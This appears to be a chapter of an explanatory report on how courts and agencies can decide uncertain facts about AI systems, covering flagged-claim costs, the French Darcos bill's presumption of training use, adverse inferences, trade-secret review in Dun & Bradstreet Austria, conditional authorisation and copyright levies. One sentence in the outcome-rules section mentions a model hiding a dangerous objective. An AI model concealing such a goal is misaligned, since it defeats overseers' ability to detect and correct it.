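| Harm from accepting one false claim | Accept every claim | Reject only flagged claims | Reject every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | €40,000 | €56,000 | €800,000 |
| €1,000 | €200,000 | €120,000 | €800,000 |
| €20,000 | €4,000,000 | €1,640,000 | €800,000 |

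If a false claim does €200 of harm, the agency should accept even flagged claims unless an objector has better evidence than the flag. If the harm is €1,000, a flag should shift the burden of proof to the claimant. If it is €20,000, the agency should demand more evidence from every claimant, even those who passed the check. The policy changes at about €333, where accepting a flagged claim does as much expected harm as rejecting it (0.75 × €333 ≈ 0.25 × €1,000). It changes again at €9,500, where accepting the 80 false claims that passed does as much harm as rejecting the 760 true ones.

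The agency can also ask for more evidence before it rejects anyone. Suppose this costs €100 per claim and always settles the matter. In the middle row, asking the 160 flagged claimants costs €16,000 and prevents €40,000 of harm from wrongful rejections. Asking the other 840 would cost €84,000 and prevent only €80,000 of harm, so it isn't quite worthwhile.

These results depend on how common false claims are. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same check would flag 12 false claims and 49 true ones, so about 80% of the people flagged would be honest. Before relying on flags, an agency should investigate a random sample of claims to estimate how many are false. It should also count the harm to applicants, which doesn't appear in its budget.

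### Presuming that a developer used a work

A legal presumption requires a court to treat a fact as true until the other side rebuts it. A French bill introduced by Senator Laure Darcos and colleagues would create one for copyright disputes. If a clue about an AI system's development, deployment or output makes it plausible that the provider used a protected work, the court would presume that it did.

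The Conseil d'État, which advises on French legislation, reviewed the bill in March 2026. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) gives examples of possible clues: the system's answers, expert reports, scientific articles, the provider's public statements, and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. One clue could be enough to raise the presumption. The provider could then rebut it with its own evidence, or ask for a court-ordered expert examination that protects its trade secrets.

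The bill presumes use, not infringement. A provider could still argue that the exception for text and data mining covered the use, and the judge would then consider whether the provider had lawful access and whether the owner had opted out. The British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position* says the bill makes providers prove either that they didn't use the work or that the use was lawful, which goes beyond what the bill presumes. The presumption also depends on a clue that the work was used. Like Company had nothing to suggest that Google had trained on its articles, so it probably would not have triggered the presumption for training.

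Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) opposes the bill, arguing that it would force developers to prove a negative, multiply lawsuits and hurt French AI companies. Industry groups warned that some models could be withdrawn from France, but *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that they didn't name any. In *Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026), a member of the National Assembly proposed deleting the bill's only article, partly because EU law already harmonises the field. The Conseil d'État had already addressed that objection, reasoning that EU law lets member states set their own rules of evidence as long as those rules don't change what counts as infringement.

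Supporters hope the presumption will work mostly outside court. According to the Sénat's summary, the bill's sponsors want to push the two sides to negotiate, after earlier talks failed. The British Copyright Council expects developers to keep traceable training records so they can rebut claims. Both effects are plausible, because a developer with no records would have a weak position in negotiations as well as at trial.

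The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time to examine it in June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale*, 2026). In November a committee voted for a compromise amendment (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026), but the next day the Assembly ran out of time again (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

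The European Parliament wants a presumption for the whole EU, with a different trigger. In its non-binding resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament asks the Commission to propose that courts presume use whenever a provider has not fully met the resolution's transparency requirements. A provider that then lost the case would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. Providers could rebut the presumption, which an earlier version would not have allowed. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) calls this change more proportionate.

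The Parliament's trigger is too broad. Providers would have to list every protected item they used, but copyright arises automatically, so nearly every blog post and holiday photograph would belong on the list. Almost no provider could comply fully, and the presumption would then cover works that nobody has reason to think the provider used. The French requirement of a clue about the particular work is better, but it favors secretive developers, because those that talk openly about their data supply more clues against themselves. A court could correct for this by accepting a weaker clue when the developer has disclosed little.

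In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises to investigate measures to strengthen rightsholders' position and help them get information, but it doesn't take up the presumption.

### Drawing conclusions from missing records

A court draws an adverse inference when it concludes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost or withheld it. A presumption like the French one can apply to any provider, while an adverse inference depends on what the particular party did with its records.

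How much a court can infer from missing records depends on how often innocent parties lose the same kind of records. Suppose companies lose harmful logs 30% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time. If the court first thought the logs were equally likely to be harmful or harmless, their loss should raise its estimate of the chance that they were harmful from 50% to 75%. But if every company in the industry deletes its logs after 30 days, the court can infer nothing from the loss.

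Under the US federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. For careless losses, the judge can order milder remedies. Intent is hard to prove, as the Tesla data dispute showed, so a company that deletes records carelessly may do better than one that keeps everything.

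The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, whatever its motive, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

An inference drawn from a missing record should extend only to what that record would have shown. If a company deleted its March logs, a court might infer that the chatbot recited the lyric in March, but the deletion doesn't show where the company got its training data. The examiner should also consider whether a privacy law required the deletion.

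### Showing the secret to an expert or a judge

A company may have the records but refuse to disclose them because they contain trade secrets. The EU's highest court dealt with this in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. She asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court held in October 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The company gave her no further information, and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the court's decision.

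CK went to court again, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to say what the company had to reveal. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, which would let her check whether the explanation was true.

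The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company might tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone doesn't count as an explanation. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see. A national law can't rule out access simply because a trade secret is involved.

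The explanation a customer needs is different from the evidence an examiner needs. CK could use a sentence such as "with two fewer unpaid bills, you would have passed", but only someone with the formula and other people's scores can check that it is true. An examiner can appoint an expert to check it in confidence and publish only the conclusion.

The method is slow. More than five years passed between CK's first victory and the ruling on what that victory entitled her to. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should submit their secrets, and more work for supervisory authorities. Confidentiality also makes it harder for the losing party to challenge the expert. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a court restrict who sees a document, but at least one person from each party, along with that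 party's lawyers, must have access. That would be a good minimum here too, except where the secret is another customer's personal data.

### Allowing the use on conditions

If the uncertainty is about how a system will behave, an examiner with the legal power can permit a limited use and collect the missing evidence. European medicines regulators do this for some drugs that meet an urgent need by granting a conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year and requires the company to complete further studies. Regulators can renew the authorisation, convert it into a full one or withdraw it.

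For an AI system that screens loan applications, the conditions might fix the model version, limit the number of cases, and require the lender to keep every log and let a person review each refusal. The permission should expire on a fixed date unless the lender applies for renewal. Otherwise customers and staff will come to depend on the system, and the authority will find it hard to withdraw permission even if the promised evidence never arrives.

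Conditions help only if someone monitors them and the possible harm is limited or reversible. They also can't settle a dispute about the past, such as which books a chatbot's developer downloaded in 2022.

### Making the rule depend on outcomes

Lawmakers can sometimes write a rule that doesn't depend on the uncertain fact. Under product liability law, an injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a faulty home robot injures someone, the court can focus on what the robot did and how safe people were entitled to expect it to be, without deciding whether its developers tested it properly.

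Many European countries have long charged a copyright levy on devices and blank discs because people use them to copy music and films at home. Collecting societies share out the money, and nobody has to prove who copied which song. A similar levy on AI companies would remove the need to find out whether a particular model had trained on a particular book.

The European Parliament opposes a version of this idea, a global licence for training in return for a flat-rate payment. It wants prices to be negotiated and to reflect the value of the content. A levy would also pay some authors whose works nobody used and take away authors' power to refuse. But a songwriter who can't afford an expert may be better off with a small, certain payment than with a right she can't prove anyone violated.

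Outcome rules work poorly where the law depends on what happened inside the company or the model. Downloading books from a pirate site can be illegal even if the chatbot never reproduces them, and a regulator who waits for a dangerous hidden objective to show in a model's behaviour may act too late. An examiner also can't adopt an outcome rule on their own authority. If a ruling depends by statute on whether a person controlled the picture, the examiner has to decide whether one did.

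### Users without logs and firms asked to prove a negative

Any rule that rewards good records favours people who knew they would need them. In the example of 1,000 claims, the agency questions 40 honest claimants whom the check flagged. If 12 of them used a free service that kept no records, those 12 lose unless the agency accepts other evidence.

The agency should first ask the service for its copy of the log. It can also accept a dated email, an earlier sketch or a witness, and it can give these more weight when a private user had no reason to keep a log. A company that makes hundreds of AI pictures for sale has less excuse for not keeping one. If an agency decides to require logs, it should announce the requirement in advance and apply it only to later works.

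Proving that a work was not in the training data is easier than critics of the French bill suggest, provided the developer kept its data. The developer can search the full dataset for the work and close copies, and use token counts and computing records to show that the dataset is complete. A court should accept a thorough search as a rebuttal, since requiring certainty would make the presumption impossible to rebut. The court should also allow for developers that never had the data. The Conseil d'État points out that a company may build an application on someone else's model without handling protected works. Under French procedure, that company can bring the model's provider into the case and pass on some or all liability.

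The cost of searching still matters, because a large developer can search an indexed dataset for thousands of works at little extra expense, while a three-person firm might spend a month answering one letter. Courts could let small firms answer similar claims together, and make claimants pay for searches they request without a plausible clue.

### Writing the ruling

A reader should be able to tell from the ruling how the examiner decided, and what would have changed the result. Suppose a court has to decide whether a chatbot can recite a songwriter's lyric. Its findings might read:

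> I find that version 2 of the chatbot could return at least 30 consecutive words of the lyric on 3 March when a user gave only the title. The court's expert obtained such a match in 4 of 100 runs with web search off, so the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%. She found no matches for 20 control lyrics written after the model's training. The hash of the weights she tested matches the one in the developer's deployment log. I rely on that log for the date, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. The parties agreed that the songwriter owns the lyric, so I have not examined that question. I make no finding about version 3 or the songwriter's other songs. Evidence that the developer was running different weights on 3 March, or that the test system fetched the lyric from elsewhere, could justify reopening this finding.

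The sentence about what the parties agreed keeps later readers from mistaking an agreed point for a finding, as people have done with the Getty judgment. The examiner should be equally careful when a claim fails. "The songwriter has not proved that the model contains her lyric" leaves open the possibility that it does, and a later claimant with a better test should not have to overcome a finding that it doesn't.

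If the burden of proof or a presumption decided the case, the court should also say so in its ruling. Otherwise, if a developer lost because it had deleted its records, later courts may read the ruling as a finding that it copied.

The conditions for reopening should be narrow enough that the loser can't rerun the same test until the result changes. Agencies can often revisit a decision more easily than courts, which have strict limits on reopening final judgments. An agency that bases a general rule on the current state of technology, as the Copyright Office did with prompts, should set a date for checking whether the technology has changed.
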